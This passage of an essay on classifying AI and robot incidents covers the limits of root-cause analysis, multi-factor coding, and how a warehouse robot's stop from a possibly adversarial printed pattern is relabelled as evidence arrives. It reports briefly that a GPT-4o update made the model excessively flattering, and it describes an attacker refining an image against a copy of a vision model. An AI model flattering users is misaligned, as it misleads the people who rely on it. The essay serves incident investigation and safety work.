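A language model's speed also doesn't make up for missing evidence. The phrase "unfamiliar image, controlled stop" gives a model no more information about the printed sheet than it gives a human coder. Language models can suggest causes for investigators to check, but a cause a model infers from a news report should count only as potential.

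### The case against root causes

Some safety researchers object to sorting accidents by root cause at all. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the choice of a root cause is often arbitrary. Every cause has an earlier cause, and investigators may stop when they reach one that is familiar or that they know how to fix. For the delivery robot, they could stop at the glare, the missing glare monitor, the manager who approved the route, or the budget that paid for only one camera.

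Leveson also points out that an accident can happen when every component works as its designers intended. The danger may come from how the parts interact, or from people and organisations that do not keep the system within safe limits. A list of broken parts would omit these causes. For example, it would omit the rule that cut the motors of Amazon's drones in mid-air, because that rule worked as designed.

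Ezell and colleagues describe a digital example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes had caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial by itself. A coder would have had no good way to choose one of those changes as the root cause.

In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) raise more practical objections to the method's use in hospitals. They argue that the name encourages people to look for a single cause. Hospitals often do the analysis under time pressure, and it can lead to weak remedies, such as reminding staff to be careful. Each hospital also tends to study its incidents separately, so others may not learn from them.

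All of this applies to companies that run robots. A warehouse could respond to the hidden pallet by telling workers to remove loose packaging, which is cheap but depends on everyone remembering. Retraining the model or relying more on the lidar would cost more but would still work when busy workers forget. If the record contains only "packaging left in aisle", the cheap remedy looks sufficient.

Nobody can count incidents without putting them into categories. Sidhu and colleagues note that finding patterns across many incidents requires a common scheme. A regulator with a thousand carefully written accounts, each explaining the cause in its own terms, could not easily tell whether stops caused by glare were becoming more common or whether three manufacturers had the same problem.

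Root-cause categories are useful for finding similar incidents, but they explain individual incidents poorly. Most of the problem comes from forms that allow only one cause per incident. A form can instead let coders select several contributing factors, from sensor faults to organisational problems, and link each one to the evidence. Regulators can then use the category counts to decide which investigations to read in full, and engineers can use the investigations to decide what to change.

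If 100 incidents are assigned an average of three factors each, the category counts add up to 300, so a chart that divides the 100 incidents among the categories will be wrong. Analysts should report how many incidents involved each factor. Coders will also vary in how many factors they record, so an accident that looks more complicated may just have had a more thorough coder.

### One stop, coded three times

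The warehouse robot's stop shows how the labels can change as evidence arrives. In the table, the investigation can end in one of two ways:

| Field | At the stop | After a day | If investigators confirm an attack | If they reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Unknown | Suspected | Confirmed | Rejected |
| Evidence about intent | None yet | The exact pattern matters, and it matches no known packaging | A contractor's laptop contains earlier versions, tested on a copy of the model | A supplier recognises its trial packaging, and a delivery note confirms it |
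| Weakness | Vision model cannot handle the pattern (potential) | The same (known) | The same (known) | The same (known) |
| Safeguards that worked | Unfamiliar-image monitor | The same | The same | The same |
| Safeguards that failed | Unknown | Unknown | Control of access to the model | Testing of new packaging |

When the machine stops, the supervisor cannot tell whether the cause was an attack or an accident. Attacks are rare, so an investigation should start by assuming there wasn't one, but the supervisor should still enter "unknown" in the record. If the supervisor enters "no attack", the security team will have no reason to investigate, and an analyst who reads the record a year later may think somebody checked.

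By the next day, the tests with scrambled patterns and the suppliers' answers have raised the chance of an attack to about 50%, using the same invented probabilities as before. That is enough to record an attack as "suspected". The security team can take over that part of the work and restrict who may see the pattern.

By then the engineers know the weakness and can start to fix it without waiting to find out who made the sheet, since the weakness is the same either way. Other warehouses with the same model also need a warning, which can describe the problem without including the printable pattern.

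Confirming an attack requires evidence of what a person did, such as the files on the contractor's laptop, which show somebody improving the pattern until it worked. If the company finds neither such files nor a supplier, it should close the investigation and leave the label as "suspected". Changing it to "rejected" because time has run out would make attacks look rarer than they are.

Public reports could follow the same stages. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models, in which a first report gives the likely cause and the final report gives the root causes. A company can therefore report quickly without claiming to know more than it does. Somebody has to make sure that companies file the final report, or the database will fill up with likely causes that were never confirmed.

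The database should keep the earlier labels, with their dates, when a coder adds a new one, so that analysts can measure how reliable early suspicions are. Suppose a company has suspected an attack 40 times, and investigators confirmed 6, rejected 25 and could not resolve 9. Between 15% and about 38% of the suspicions were correct, depending on the unresolved cases. A company that overwrites the "suspected" label cannot calculate this range, and will have to guess how seriously to take the next suspected attack.
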